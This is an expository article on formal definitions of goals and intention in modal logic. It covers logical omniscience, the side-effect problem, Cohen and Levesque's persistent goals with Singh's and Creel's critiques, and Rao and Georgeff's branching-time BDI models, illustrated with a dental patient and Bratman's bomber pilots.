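# Formal definitions of goals and the problem of logical omniscience

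## Possible worlds, goals and closure under logical consequence

A formal definition of a goal states, in logic or mathematics, the conditions under which an agent has something as a goal. Logicians and computer scientists write such definitions to specify how a rational agent should behave, and to reason about whether a given agent, human or artificial, behaves that way. Ordinary words like "wish", "want" and "intend" are too loose for this. For example, two people may agree that a robot "wants" to deliver a parcel but disagree about whether it also wants the parcel to leave the depot.

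The standard tool for defining goals formally is possible-worlds semantics, which logicians first developed for knowledge and belief. Its best-known defect is logical omniscience, which means that an agent modelled this way knows every logical consequence of what it knows. When the same semantics is applied to goals, every logical consequence of a goal is also a goal. *Pro-attitudes* (1994), a short survey of logics of goals and desires, calls adapting possible worlds to goals the obvious approach, then illustrates the problem with a person who has the goal of going to the dentist but not the goal of suffering the pain that comes with it.

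### Worlds and arrows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* traces the formal study of knowledge and belief to G. H. von Wright's work of 1951, and credits the interpretation in terms of possible worlds to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, explains the idea with the weather. Someone who does not know whether it is raining has to consider both a wet situation and a dry one. Looking out of the window rules one of them out, so learning more leaves fewer possibilities. A possible world is a way things could be that is complete as far as some chosen language can describe it, so every sentence of the language is either true or false there. Hintikka came to prefer the word "scenarios" and called philosophers' use of "possible worlds" "a symptom of intellectual megalomania".

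A language with two basic sentences is enough for an example. Let f stand for "the tooth is filled" and p for "the patient feels pain", both about one afternoon's appointment. There are then four worlds, which one can picture as four dots on a sheet of paper:

- World 1: the tooth is filled and the patient feels pain.
- World 2: the tooth is filled and the patient feels no pain.
- World 3: the tooth is not filled and the patient feels pain.
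- World 4: the tooth is not filled and the patient feels no pain.

Suppose the dentist falls ill and the appointment never takes place, so that world 4 is the actual one. Now draw an arrow from world 4 to every world that fits the patient's goals. A set of arrows like this is an accessibility relation, and the worlds at the arrowheads are accessible from world 4. If the patient cares about the filling and nothing else, the arrows lead to worlds 1 and 2. Write Gφ for "the agent has φ as a goal", where φ may be any sentence. The definition is then:

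Gφ is true at a world if and only if φ is true at every world to which a goal arrow leads from there.

In the picture, f is true at both accessible worlds, so Gf is true. The sentence p is true at world 1 and false at world 2, so Gp and G¬p are both false. This means the patient has neither pain nor the absence of pain as a goal.

Other attitudes have their own arrows. Belief arrows lead to the worlds that the patient's beliefs leave open. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a handbook chapter on logics of belief, desire and intention, describes a system by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff in which belief, goal and intention each have a separate relation but share the same form of truth condition. The worlds in that system are branching trees of possible futures, with much more structure than the four dots, but an agent still has something as a goal when it is true at all goal-accessible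 worlds.

In the dentist example, the patient believes that a filling causes pain. The belief arrows therefore lead to worlds 1, 3 and 4 but not world 2, and the conditional f→p ("if f, then p") is true at every world they reach.

### Why closure follows

Logicians call an operator normal when its truth condition is "true at all accessible worlds". Every normal operator applies to all tautologies, because a tautology, such as "the tooth is filled or it is not", is true at every world. It is also closed under consequence, because when φ entails ψ, ψ is true at every world where φ is true.

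1. Let φ be a tautology. Then φ is true at every world, and so at every goal-accessible world. Hence Gφ.
2. Let φ entail ψ, and suppose Gφ. Then φ is true at every goal-accessible world. Each of those worlds makes ψ true as well. Hence Gψ.

Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, give a more general form of the second argument, applied to belief. If every sentence in a set is true at all the agent's worlds, then so is anything that follows from the set as a whole. Applied to goals, this means that two goals can generate a third that neither entails alone.

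The proof doesn't depend on what the arrows mean, so redrawing them changes which everyday sentences count as goals but leaves goals closed under logical consequence. The patient who wants a filling also has the goal that either the tooth be filled or the moon be made of cheese, and the goal that every theorem of logic hold, including those too long for anyone to read. To avoid these results, a theorist has to change something other than the arrows. Some theorists admit impossible worlds, where the laws of logic fail. Others replace the truth condition, as in minimal models, and still others supplement it with an awareness set, a list of the sentences the agent is aware of.

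### Entailed goals, known entailments and believed consequences

Discussions of the problem often run together three claims about an agent:

- Entailed goals: if φ entails ψ and the agent has φ as a goal, then it has ψ as a goal.
- Known entailments: if φ entails ψ, then the agent knows that φ→ψ.
- Believed consequences: if the agent has φ as a goal and believes that φ→ψ, then it has ψ as a goal.

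The claim about known entailments is only about reasoning power. It holds whenever the knowledge operator is normal, and it could be true of an agent with no particular aims. An agent could also have all the entailed goals without recognising any of the entailments.

The dentist example concerns believed consequences. A filling does not logically entail pain, since world 2, where the patient has a filling without pain, is consistent. With goal arrows to worlds 1 and 2, the operator G is normal, so the patient's goals are closed under entailment. The patient also believes that f→p, yet p is not a goal. Closure under entailment therefore does not make pain a goal unless the goal arrows are also linked to the belief arrows.

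Suppose a theory requires an agent to choose its goal worlds from the worlds it believes possible, since there seems little point in aiming at what one believes cannot happen. World 2 then drops out, the only goal arrow left leads to world 1, and Gp is true. Meyer and colleagues find this requirement in the theory of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, where it governs the notion of preference used to build up intention. They also point out that, under this requirement, an agent that believes something to be true must also prefer it to be true.

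*Pro-attitudes* treats the pain of a dentist visit as a logical consequence of the goal of going. Meyer and colleagues instead say that a person who intends to go to the dentist, and believes that going will cause pain, does not necessarily intend to have pain. Their version is more accurate, and it shows that a definition of goals has to block the inference from the intention and the belief to an intention to have pain.

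If an agent knows all entailments and has as a goal whatever it believes follows from its goals, then it has every goal that its goals entail, because it believes what it knows. The converse is false, as the arrows to worlds 1 and 2 showed.

Closure under logical consequence fails for goals for a different reason than it fails for knowledge. Someone who misses a consequence of what he knows could, in principle, have found it by thinking harder. But a dental patient with unlimited powers of deduction, who wants a filling and is certain that it will hurt, still need not have the pain as a goal. A better account of limited reasoning may therefore solve the problem of logical omniscience for knowledge without resolving the dentist example.

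### Seven test principles

In *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework* (1997), van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek drew up a list of principles for testing any definition. KARO is a logic of agents' knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. In the list, X stands for the attitude being tested (wish, goal or intention), and a sentence is valid when it is true at every world of every model. The signs ∧, ∨ and ↔ mean "and", "or" and "if and only if".

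| Label | Principle | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| LO1 | Closure under implication | If Xφ and X(φ→ψ), then Xψ |
| LO2 | Tautologies as goals | If φ is valid, then Xφ is valid |
| LO3 | Closure under valid implication | If φ→ψ is valid, then Xφ→Xψ is valid |
| LO4 | Replacement of equivalents | If φ↔ψ is valid, then Xφ↔Xψ is valid |
| LO5 | Combining | If Xφ and Xψ, then X(φ∧ψ) |
| LO6 | Weakening to a disjunction | If Xφ, then X(φ∨ψ) |
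| LO7 | Consistency | Never both Xφ and X¬φ |

LO1 and LO3 make up the side-effect problem, in which an agent also acquires as goals whatever comes along with its goals. Van Linder and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that wants its teeth restored but does not want the inevitable pain. LO3 does not apply to this example because the link between filling and pain is not a law of logic. LO1 applies only if the agent also wishes f→p or has it as a goal, which means that every accessible world with a filling is a world with pain.

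LO2 is called the transference problem because what is inevitable carries over into the agent's goals. If goal worlds must be belief worlds, the problem takes a wider form, in which an agent has as a goal whatever it believes to be inevitable. For example, an agent that believes the sun will inevitably rise in the east has the sunrise as a goal, though hardly any agent desires it. LO2 alone would not make the sunrise a goal, because it is a fact of astronomy, not a tautology.

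Van Linder and colleagues argue against the principle that liking two things separately implies liking them together. They describe someone who likes a sandwich with peanut butter and likes a sandwich with Camembert, but does not like the two together. A normal modal operator cannot represent this person, because if each sandwich is present at every accessible world, both are present at every accessible world.

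Their counterexample to weakening is an agent that wants to be painted green but does not want the disjunction "green or crushed under a steamroller". They compare it with Ross's paradox in deontic logic, the logic of obligation: a person who is obliged to post a letter is not, intuitively, obliged to post it or burn it. The disjunction is objectionable because an agent that adopted it as a goal in its own right could achieve it by being crushed. Van Linder and colleagues rightly class weakening as a special case of the side-effect problem, since φ always entails φ∨ψ.

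They are more lenient about LO4, the replacement of equivalents, which they think is not very harmful and perhaps even desirable, depending on how rational the agent is required to be. The drawback for belief, Klassen and colleagues note, is that an agent that believes any one tautology must believe all of them, because all tautologies are equivalent. LO4 also has a odd but less serious consequence for goals. Since f is equivalent to "the tooth is filled painfully or filled painlessly", a patient whose goal is f also has a goal that mentions pain, even if the patient has never thought about pain.

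People often have contradictory wishes, so van Linder and colleagues hold that a logic of wishes must do without LO7, the consistency principle. They hold that a logic of goals must include it, because trying to fulfil two contradictory wishes at once is hardly rational.

Van Linder and colleagues model wishes with a normal operator and find that it satisfies the whole list except LO7. That exception seems right, but the model allows conflicting wishes only in a crude way. No possible world makes both φ and ¬φ true, so an agent can wish for both only at a world from which no worlds are accessible through the wish relation. Every sentence is then trivially true at all accessible worlds, so the agent wishes for everything. The model therefore cannot represent a patient who wants the filling and also wants to avoid it, without wishing for everything else too. This is a real limitation, since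 they themselves say that human agents will almost always have conflicting wishes.

The principles depend on one another, which limits what a definition can achieve. LO1 and LO2 together imply LO3, LO4, LO5 and LO6. For example, combining follows from the tautology φ→(ψ→(φ∧ψ)) by putting X in front of it, using LO2, and then applying LO1 twice. Less obviously, weakening and replacement of equivalents are enough to produce the side-effect problem. If φ entails ψ, then ψ is equivalent to φ∨ψ. An agent with φ as a goal has φ∨ψ as a goal by weakening, and so has ψ as a goal by replacement of equivalents. A theorist who accepts LO4 must therefore reject LO6 to avoid LO3.

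### The defence of closure

Hintikka noticed the problem in 1962, before it had its present name, but kept his rules. On Jago's account, he conceded that his operator does not capture the everyday notion of knowledge and gave it another reading. Suppose a person claims to know certain things, and someone can show him, by an argument he would accept, that q follows from them. It would then be irrational for him to keep saying that he does not know whether q. Hintikka called such a position indefensible, and read the closure of knowledge as a rule about which positions are defensible. The person would have come to know q on his own if he had followed the consequences of his knowledge far enough.

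Critics soon attacked the terminology. Roderick Chisholm objected that if someone has failed to draw a consequence, the statement reporting his ignorance may be true, and the neglect is his. Jago raises a deeper objection. If "indefensible" depends on arguments the person would accept, it does not match Hintikka's logic. Nearly everyone accepts that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, yet it does not follow in the logic that everyone knows this. Conversely, some valid arguments contain sentences too long for anyone to take in. If "indefensible" means only that a proof exists, it matches the logic perfectly but explains nothing, because closure under provable consequence was what needed defending. In 1975 Hintikka changed his approach and included subtly inconsistent worlds among the possibilities a person has to consider.

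Computer scientists took up a different reading, in which Hintikka's operator describes what follows from an agent's knowledge and not the knowledge itself. According to Klassen and colleagues, Hintikka had mentioned this possibility without favouring it. Levesque (1984) built on it in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, seeking a kind of belief better suited to knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with storing information in a form that programs can reason with. Levesque's implicit belief covers everything that follows from what the agent believes, so closure is correct for it. Explicit belief covers what the agent actually believes, and it needs a separate, weaker logic that is also easier to compute with.

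The appeal to implicit belief is a much stronger defence than the appeal to ideal reasoners. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Klassen and colleagues quote, argued in 1991 that information processing makes no sense as an activity of an agent that already has all the consequences of its information. This is an objection to treating a logically omniscient agent as a harmless simplification of a real one. It does not apply to implicit belief, because a program may spend hours computing what its database already implies.

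Van Linder and colleagues extend the defence to wishes. They argue that wishes are implicit in Levesque's sense, so the agent does not explicitly desire all of them. They also describe wishes as passive, a term borrowed from Castelfranchi and co-workers, meaning that wishes do not by themselves determine what the agent does. On this view, an agent can harmlessly wish for all the logical consequences of its wishes.

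This helps with the dentist example only if "implicit" has a weaker meaning for goals than for beliefs. An agent who thinks further can make an implicit belief explicit, and is usually better informed as a result, but further thought does not turn the pain a patient expects into one of the patient's aims. In the weaker sense, G picks out whatever is true at every world where the agent's goals are met. If a filling without pain is impossible, pain is part of every outcome that satisfies the patient, and a doctor planning the afternoon may want to know that.

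Closure is less plausible for a goal that guides action. Meyer and colleagues summarise Michael Bratman's view that an intention guides deliberation and triggers further planning. A patient who intended the pain in that sense would look for ways to bring it about, and would treat an offer of anaesthetic as an obstacle. Van Linder and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept closure for implicit and passive wishes, but say that it would be a severe problem for goals, which are explicit and active.

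## Cohen and Levesque's primitive goals, 1987 to 1990

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, distinguished what an agent intends from what it merely expects to follow from its intended actions. His example is a pair of pilots. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will frighten the enemy into surrender. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. He has weighed their deaths against the value of destroying the factory and decided to go ahead. Both pilots expect to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends to.

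Bratman explained the difference by how an intention guides planning. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when the school is full. Suppose each pilot considers a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject it because it conflicts with what he intends, while Strategic Bomber has no such reason. If the children survive the raid, Terror Bomber will try again, but Strategic Bomber won't if the factory has been destroyed.

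Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to capture this in logic, first in a short conference paper, *Intention = Choice + Commitment* (1987), and then at length in *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They claimed to show how an agent can avoid intending all the foreseen side effects of what it intends. They treated belief and goal as primitive attitudes, which the theory does not define in terms of others, and constructed intention from the two. The fullest restatement of their system is a master's thesis by Creel (2005), *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. According to Creel, Cohen and Levesque meant the theory as a specification for people who design artificial agents, not as a logic in which agents would reason about each other's minds. Designers who used it include Nicholas Jennings, for industrial robots, and Milind Tambe, for STEAM, an architecture for teams of programs.

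### From time-lines to intentions

A possible world in this theory is a time-line, an unbranching sequence of events that runs from the past into the future. A sentence can be false at one moment of a time-line and true at a later one. □φ means that φ is true now and always will be, and ◇φ means that φ is true now or will be at some later time.

Belief arrows and goal arrows work as in the four-dot picture of the dental appointment, and the two attitudes are written BEL φ and GOAL φ. The worlds at the ends of the goal arrows are the agent's chosen worlds. There is always at least one arrow of each kind, so an agent never has contradictory beliefs or GOALs. Cohen and Levesque also require every chosen world to be a belief world, a constraint they call realism. This is the link that turned the patient's pain into a goal in the four-dot picture.

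The remaining notions build on these two operators:

1. **Later.** LATER φ means that φ is false now but will be true at some time.
2. **Achievement goal.** The agent has φ as an achievement goal if GOAL(LATER φ) holds and it believes that φ is false now.
3. **Persistent goal.** The agent has φ as a persistent goal if φ is an achievement goal, and the agent will not give up GOAL(LATER φ) before it comes to believe either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.
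4. **Intention to act.** The agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having done that action immediately after believing that it was about to do it.
5. **Intention to bring something about.** The agent intends φ if it has the persistent goal of having done some action that ended with φ true. Just before acting, it must have believed that some action of its own would lead to φ, and it must not have ruled out that this particular action would.

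The belief requirements in the last two definitions exclude accidents. If a patient intends to get rid of a bad tooth and then knocks it out in a fall, she has got what she wanted without carrying out her intention.

The third definition introduces commitment. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) describes an agent that meets this definition as fanatically committed, since only success or impossibility can release the agent. Cohen and Levesque also allow a relativized commitment, which the agent may drop when it comes to believe that some further condition holds. For example, a patient might be committed to catching the ten o'clock bus only as long as she has an appointment to get to.

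### Whatever the agent believes is a GOAL

Realism makes every belief a GOAL, because whatever is true at all the belief worlds is also true at the chosen worlds among them.

An agent's goals also include whatever the agent believes they imply. Suppose that GOAL φ holds and the agent believes φ→ψ. Anything the agent believes is also a GOAL, so φ and φ→ψ are both true in every chosen world. Therefore ψ is true in every chosen world too, and GOAL ψ holds.

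The expected sunrise is therefore a GOAL whatever else the agent has chosen. The dental patient's pain is a GOAL only if she has chosen the filling or already believes that she will end up in the dentist's chair whatever she does.

GOAL is a normal operator with consistency added, so it satisfies all seven of van Linder and colleagues' test principles, including the closure principles that they accepted for wishes but not for goals. KARO therefore makes wishes the primitive attitude and derives goals from them. The closure principles seem to be a decisive objection to GOAL if the operator is taken to mean what the word "goal" ordinarily means.

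Cohen and Levesque can reply that GOAL was never meant to carry that meaning. Creel glosses an agent's GOALs as the alternatives it implicitly chooses. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in a paper with the same title as the thesis, rename the operator "choose", following Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin. On this reading, it is true that the patient has chosen a future in which she feels pain, and the important question is whether she is also committed to the pain or intends it. Realism has the advantage of guaranteeing that an agent never aims at what it believes will not happen, but the definition of a persistent goal then has to exclude the side effects that realism allows.

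### How a persistent goal can leave out a side effect

The achievement condition requires an agent to believe that its persistent goal is false now. An agent therefore cannot have a tautology as a persistent goal, or anything else it already believes to be true, such as that the sun rises in the east. This removes the transference problem for logical truths and for known facts about the present.

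The passage of time also helps with the person who likes peanut butter and Camembert, but not together. He can have a persistent goal of eating each. In every world he chooses, he eats a peanut butter sandwich at breakfast and a Camembert sandwich at supper, and he never has both at once. So the combining principle fails, as van Linder and colleagues say it should.

Cohen and Levesque describe two ways an agent can avoid being committed to the side effects of its goals. The agent may already believe that the side effect holds, so there is nothing left to achieve, or it may later give up the belief that connects the side effect with the goal.

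The first way out applies to many dental patients, who go to the dentist because they have toothache. Such a patient believes that she is in pain now, so "the patient is in pain" cannot be an achievement goal for her. This result depends on how the side effect is worded and has nothing to do with her aims. Before the appointment, she knows that "the patient is in pain from the drill" is false, so the first way out does not cover that wording. An agent with no opinion on whether the side effect already holds also lacks the achievement goal, because such a goal requires believing that it does not.

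The second way out relies on the condition for dropping a goal. Suppose that a patient without toothache has the filling as a persistent goal and believes that fillings always hurt. Future pain is then a GOAL and also an achievement goal. The next day she reads about anaesthetics. She still wants the filling, but her chosen worlds now include some in which it is painless, so future pain is no longer a GOAL. She dropped it without believing either that she was in pain or that she never would be, so it was not a persistent goal even on the first day.

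Creel lists the possible links between a goal and its side effect, from a mere fact to a logical equivalence. The table applies them to a patient who has a persistent goal of getting the filling and believes she is not in pain now.

| Link between filling and pain | Must future pain be a GOAL? | How pain can fail to be a persistent goal |
|---|---|---|
| "If filled, then in pain" is true at present | No | She may choose worlds where the filling is painless |
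| She believes that it is true at present | No | Her belief does not cover the time of the appointment |
| She believes that it will always be true | Yes | She may stop believing it |
| She will always believe that it will always be true | Yes | She may become unsure whether she is in pain, or give up the filling as impossible |
| The filling logically entails pain | Yes | She may become unsure whether she is in pain, or give up the filling as impossible |
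| The filling and the pain are logically equivalent | Yes | It cannot |

The inference from filling to pain is invalid in every row but the last, and Creel concludes that the persistent goal has "appropriately weak logic". But a single exception makes an inference invalid, and the exceptions in the fourth and fifth rows are peculiar.

A patient might never hear of anaesthetics, always believe that fillings hurt, always be able to tell whether she is in pain, and eventually have her tooth filled. Until then, future pain remains a GOAL because the filling is a GOAL and she always believes that it will hurt. Once she believes that the tooth is filled, she believes that she is in pain, so she may drop the goal under the definition. The pain meets every condition in the definition, so it was a persistent goal from the start.

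The remaining exception is a patient who learns that her tooth cannot be filled. She stops choosing worlds with pain in them although pain is still possible, so the pain was not a persistent goal. Relativized commitment removes even this exception. If the pain is a goal relative to the filling's still being possible, it counts as a commitment until the filling becomes impossible, at which point the patient may drop it.

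The same reasoning applies to Strategic Bomber. He believes throughout that if the factory is in ruins, the children are dead. He knows they are alive now, and he succeeds in destroying the factory, so their deaths are one of his persistent goals. If he is also aware at each stage of holding this belief, he satisfies the fifth definition and therefore intends their deaths. The theory handles Bratman's example correctly only if the pilot changes his mind about the school, loses track of whether the children are alive, or finds that he cannot destroy the factory. Creel says the persistent goal solves the side-effect problem in many cases but not perfectly, as Cohen and Levesque admit. In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), Rao and Georgeff likewise found that the theory does not solve all the side-effect problems, and they proposed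 an alternative.

The trouble arises because persistence depends on what the agent will in fact do, not on what it would do if its beliefs were different. Suppose two patients have the same beliefs and goals today, but only one will come across a leaflet about anaesthetics tomorrow. By the definition, only the patient who will not see the leaflet is committed to the pain today. Bratman's distinction does not depend on what will happen in this way. Strategic Bomber would be glad to learn that someone had evacuated the school, even if nobody ever does. Creel notices the related oddity that an agent can be wrong about its own commitments, because it need not be aware of the condition about dropping its goals.

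The same difficulty arises with events that an agent merely expects, even if they are not side effects of its actions. An agent that stays awake all night believes that the sun is not up but will be later. By realism, it has the later sunrise as a GOAL. It keeps this GOAL until it sees the sun, when it may drop it, so the sunrise is a persistent goal. Requiring an action for intention helps little because, as Creel points out, the semantics contains no causal links between actions and results. An agent may plan to light a fire just before dawn and foresee that the sun will be up when it has finished. If it keeps these expectations, and knows that it will still have them when it begins, it intends the sun to be up.

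Two of the seven test principles show how the system's remaining weaknesses are connected. Replacement of equivalents always holds for persistent goals. Weakening to a disjunction must therefore sometimes fail, because the two principles together would bring back closure under entailment, but it fails only in unusual cases. In an ordinary case, someone who wants to be painted green, believes that he is neither green nor crushed under a steamroller, and is then painted green had "green or crushed" as a persistent goal.

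### Singh's criticism

Munindar Singh criticized the theory on different grounds in *A Critical Examination of the Cohen-Levesque Theory of Intentions* (1992). As Creel presents them, his three objections concern the relation between intention and action.

The first is about a theorem that Cohen and Levesque call "From persistence to eventualities". Suppose that an agent has φ as a persistent goal, that its beliefs in φ are always correct, and that it does not come to believe φ impossible before dropping the goal. Then φ will come true. The proof is short:

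1. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent persists for ever, so at some time the agent drops the goal.
2. By the definition of a persistent goal, it must by then have believed either that φ was true or that φ never would be.
3. The second possibility is excluded by hypothesis, so at some time the agent believed φ.
4. The agent is always right when it believes φ, so φ was true at that time.

Singh imagined having a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then Chancellor of Germany, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh could easily have this goal, never come to think it impossible, and never falsely believe that Kohl was on the summit. It would follow that Kohl gets to the top, even if neither man does anything to bring this about and Kohl doesn't know of the goal.

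The objection is sound, but it counts more against the assumption in the first step than against the definition of a persistent goal. If no agent can persist forever, the logic has no model in which Singh hopes forever while Kohl stays at home. Singh drew a similar conclusion. The assumption limits how long an agent can keep a goal, but it does not stop the agent from putting off action indefinitely. The theory also lacks a principle of fairness, under which an action that an agent attempts repeatedly will eventually succeed.

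Singh's second objection is that, under the theory, an agent cannot intend to do the same thing twice in a row. An intention to act is a persistent goal of having done the action, and the agent must believe that it has not just done it. If a dentist asks a patient to rinse again just after she has rinsed her mouth on purpose, she cannot intend the second rinse, because she believes that she has just rinsed. The objection also refutes Cohen and Levesque's claim that an agent who intends to do one action and then another intends to do the first. Creel's example is a farmer who plans to grow alfalfa this season and beans the next. If he also grew alfalfa last season, he can intend the two-season plan but not its first half.

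The third objection concerns agents with several things to do. Under the definition, an agent fulfils an intention towards a sequence of actions only if he believed just beforehand that exactly this sequence was about to happen. Someone who intends to cook dinner and to write a letter, but does not yet know whether he will write while the potatoes boil, has no such belief about either sequence. He may therefore do both and still have fulfilled neither intention.

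These failures are serious for a theory meant to guide the design of agents, which have to repeat actions and switch between tasks. They have the same source as the problem of the dentist's pain. In each case, the theory tries to define intention in terms of a goal about what will have happened and conditions on belief, neither of which represents the agent's reason for acting.

### Creel and Ioerger's repair

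Creel, who wrote the thesis under Thomas Ioerger, tried to supply such a reason by proposing that an agent intends an action for the sake of an expected outcome. A second action can be intentional because its intended result differs from that of the first. A lumberjack who chops twice wants the second blow to deepen the cut, and someone who rings an alarm again a second later wants to warn the people who are within earshot then.

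Creel and colleagues then distinguish weak and strong intention. An agent weakly intends φ if it has the persistent goal of having done some action that ended with φ true. It need not have a plan yet, so the cook can weakly intend both the dinner and the letter and fit the steps together as he goes. An agent strongly intends φ if, in addition, there is a particular course of action that it believes it is about to carry out and believes will end with φ true.

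A new assumption, No infinite deferral, says that if an agent has a persistent goal and does not come to believe it impossible before dropping it, then at some time the agent will strongly intend it. Singh would at some point have to believe that he was about to do something that would put Kohl on the summit. This ties success to action, as Singh asked. But the proof of the Everest theorem uses only the old assumption and the definition of a persistent goal, so adding a new assumption does not block it. The old assumption has to be dropped, and Creel drops it in the thesis.

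The treatment of repeated actions has a technical flaw. Creel and colleagues represent an expected outcome as a set of whole time-lines, so whether a time-line belongs to the set does not depend on the moment. Suppose the lumberjack knows he has just chopped and believes that the chop did not produce the outcome he now wants. Then none of his belief worlds belongs to the set. By realism, none of his chosen worlds does either, so he cannot have the goal of producing that outcome with the next chop. Representing an outcome as a set of pairs, each a time-line and a moment, fixes the flaw, because the same time-line can then be excluded at the moment after the first chop and included at the moment after the second.

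Creel and colleagues acknowledge that their version keeps some of the side-effect problem, for which they cite an analysis by Francesco Orilia (1996), and all of the problem of logical omniscience. This was hard to avoid, since they left realism and the persistent goal unchanged. The new definitions handle the Strategic Bomber case worse than the old ones. They no longer mention what the agent believed before acting, so the argument no longer requires him to be aware of his own beliefs. As he releases the bombs, he believes that he is about to do something that will end with the factory in ruins, and therefore with the children dead, so by these definitions he strongly intends both.

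## Separating goals from beliefs, 1991 to 1995

Under Cohen and Levesque's realism, every chosen world must be a belief world, so whatever an agent believes is also one of its GOALs. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) looked for a looser link between beliefs and goals that would still stop an agent from adopting goals it believes it cannot achieve. They also gave possible worlds a new structure and treated intention as a third basic attitude with its own accessible worlds, instead of building it out of beliefs and goals.

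### Worlds as trees

Each world in Rao and Georgeff's model is a time tree, with a single past and a future whose branches represent choices. A patient who can either go to the dentist or stay at home has both futures open to her within one world. If she does not know whether the dentist is at work today, the model represents her uncertainty with two worlds, one for each possibility, because she cannot settle the matter by choosing. They compare this with a decision tree, where the outcomes at a chance node correspond to different worlds and the options at a decision node correspond to branches within one world.

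Two new operators describe the branches. A sentence is optional if it is true on at least one path into the future, and inevitable if it is true on every path. While the patient is still deciding, optional ◇f is true because her tooth is eventually filled on one path, but inevitable ◇f is false because she stays at home on another.

GOAL keeps its usual truth condition, truth at all goal-accessible worlds. Rao and Georgeff describe goals informally as chosen desires. Desires may conflict, but goals have to be consistent with one another, and the agent has to believe that it can achieve them. Consistency follows from requiring at least one goal world. For achievability they introduce a condition called strong realism:

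For every belief world, there is a goal world that is a sub-world of it.

A sub-world is what remains of a tree after cutting off some of its branches and changing nothing else. The agent goes through the worlds it believes possible and, in each, keeps the futures it would like. A short argument shows why its goals are then achievable by its own lights:

1. Suppose that optional ◇f is true at every goal world.
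2. By strong realism, any belief world contains one of these goal worlds.
3. The goal world has a path on which the tooth is eventually filled. The belief world has the same path, because a sub-world only leaves branches out.
4. So optional ◇f is true at every belief world, and the agent believes that the filling is an option.

The same argument applies to facts about the present, so an agent can have "the tooth is filled" as a GOAL only if it believes that the tooth is already filled. Expressing an aim in this logic therefore requires referring to the future, for instance by writing GOAL(inevitable ◇f).

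Strong realism also depends on worlds being trees. A time-line has no branches to cut, so its only sub-world is itself. If Cohen and Levesque had adopted strong realism for their time-lines, every belief world would have been a goal world, and an agent's goals would have been limited to what it already believed.

### The painless filling

Strong realism requires something of every belief world, but it leaves room for further goal worlds that lie in no belief world at all. Three trees show how this helps the dental patient:

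- Tree B is her only belief world. She can go to the dentist, in which case her tooth is filled and she feels pain, or stay at home, in which case neither happens.
- Tree G1 is tree B without the branch on which she stays at home. It is one of her goal worlds.
- Tree G2 is her other goal world. In it she goes to the dentist, and her tooth is filled without pain.

Strong realism holds because tree B contains G1. The tooth is eventually filled on every path in both goal worlds, so the filling is a goal. Pain is not a goal, because it never occurs in G2. Yet the patient is certain that fillings hurt, because they do throughout tree B.

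Only the painless tree keeps pain from being a goal in this example. In tree B, every path with a filling also has pain, and pruning the tree doesn't change that. If every goal world were a sub-world of a belief world, pain would therefore still be a goal.

Rao and Georgeff state the general result in two propositions. The first covers the transference problem, in which inevitable facts become goals. By Proposition 1, an agent can believe φ without having φ as a goal. The proof has two cases. If the belief is about an option, pruning is enough. The patient believes that staying at home is an option, but both of her goal worlds lack that branch, so keeping the option open is not one of her goals. If the belief is that something is inevitable, pruning cannot help, because what is true on every path remains true when some paths are removed. The agent then needs a goal world outside its beliefs,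 in which the inevitable thing does not happen.

Proposition 2 covers side effects. An agent can have φ as a goal and believe that φ→ψ is inevitably always true without having ψ as a goal. In the patient's case, φ is the statement that she will inevitably get the filling, and ψ is the statement that she will inevitably feel pain. At G2, φ is true and ψ is false.

Both propositions remain true even if the agent must hold the belief forever. Rao and Georgeff point out that Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals could not handle this case. The unchanging beliefs of a patient who never hears of anaesthetics no longer make pain one of her goals. The treatment of Bratman's pilots also improves. Strategic Bomber has a goal world in which the factory is in ruins and the children are alive, although he believes this cannot happen, while Terror Bomber has no such goal world. This places the difference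 between them where Bratman did, in what would currently satisfy each pilot.

This separation requires some strange goal worlds. If an agent believes that the earth is round and that the sun will rise, but has neither as a goal, there must be a goal world in which the earth is not round and one in which the sun does not rise. Rao and Georgeff describe goal worlds as situations the agent desires to be in, but hardly anyone desires to be in worlds like these. It is better to read a goal world as one where all the agent's goals are met, whatever else is true there. A patient who wants a tooth filled can then have a goal world in which the tooth is filled and the sun does not rise, because none of the patient's goals concern the sun.

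A more serious weakness is that Proposition 2 does not distinguish side effects from necessary means. Suppose the patient believes that she will get her filling only if she makes an appointment. By the same reasoning as for pain, she may have the filling as a goal but not the appointment, provided that in some goal world her tooth is filled without one. Yet someone who wants a filling should take steps to make the appointment, while remaining indifferent to the pain. Rao and Georgeff leave to later work the question of how agents form intentions through deliberation, and a theory of that process would have to include the missing distinction.

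Beliefs about side effects still matter for planning. Rao and Georgeff note that a patient who expects pain can use this belief when deciding whether to take a strong painkiller with her. Under Bratman's test, she foresees the pain but does not intend it, because she prepares for it but does nothing to bring it about.

### Commitment outside the definition

Intentions are related to goals as goals are to beliefs. Every goal world contains an intention world as a sub-world, and some intention worlds may lie in no goal world. The definition of an intention no longer specifies how long it lasts. Rao and Georgeff use separate axioms to describe different kinds of agent. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops an intention when it no longer believes that success is an option. An open-minded agent also drops an intention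 when success is no longer among its goals.

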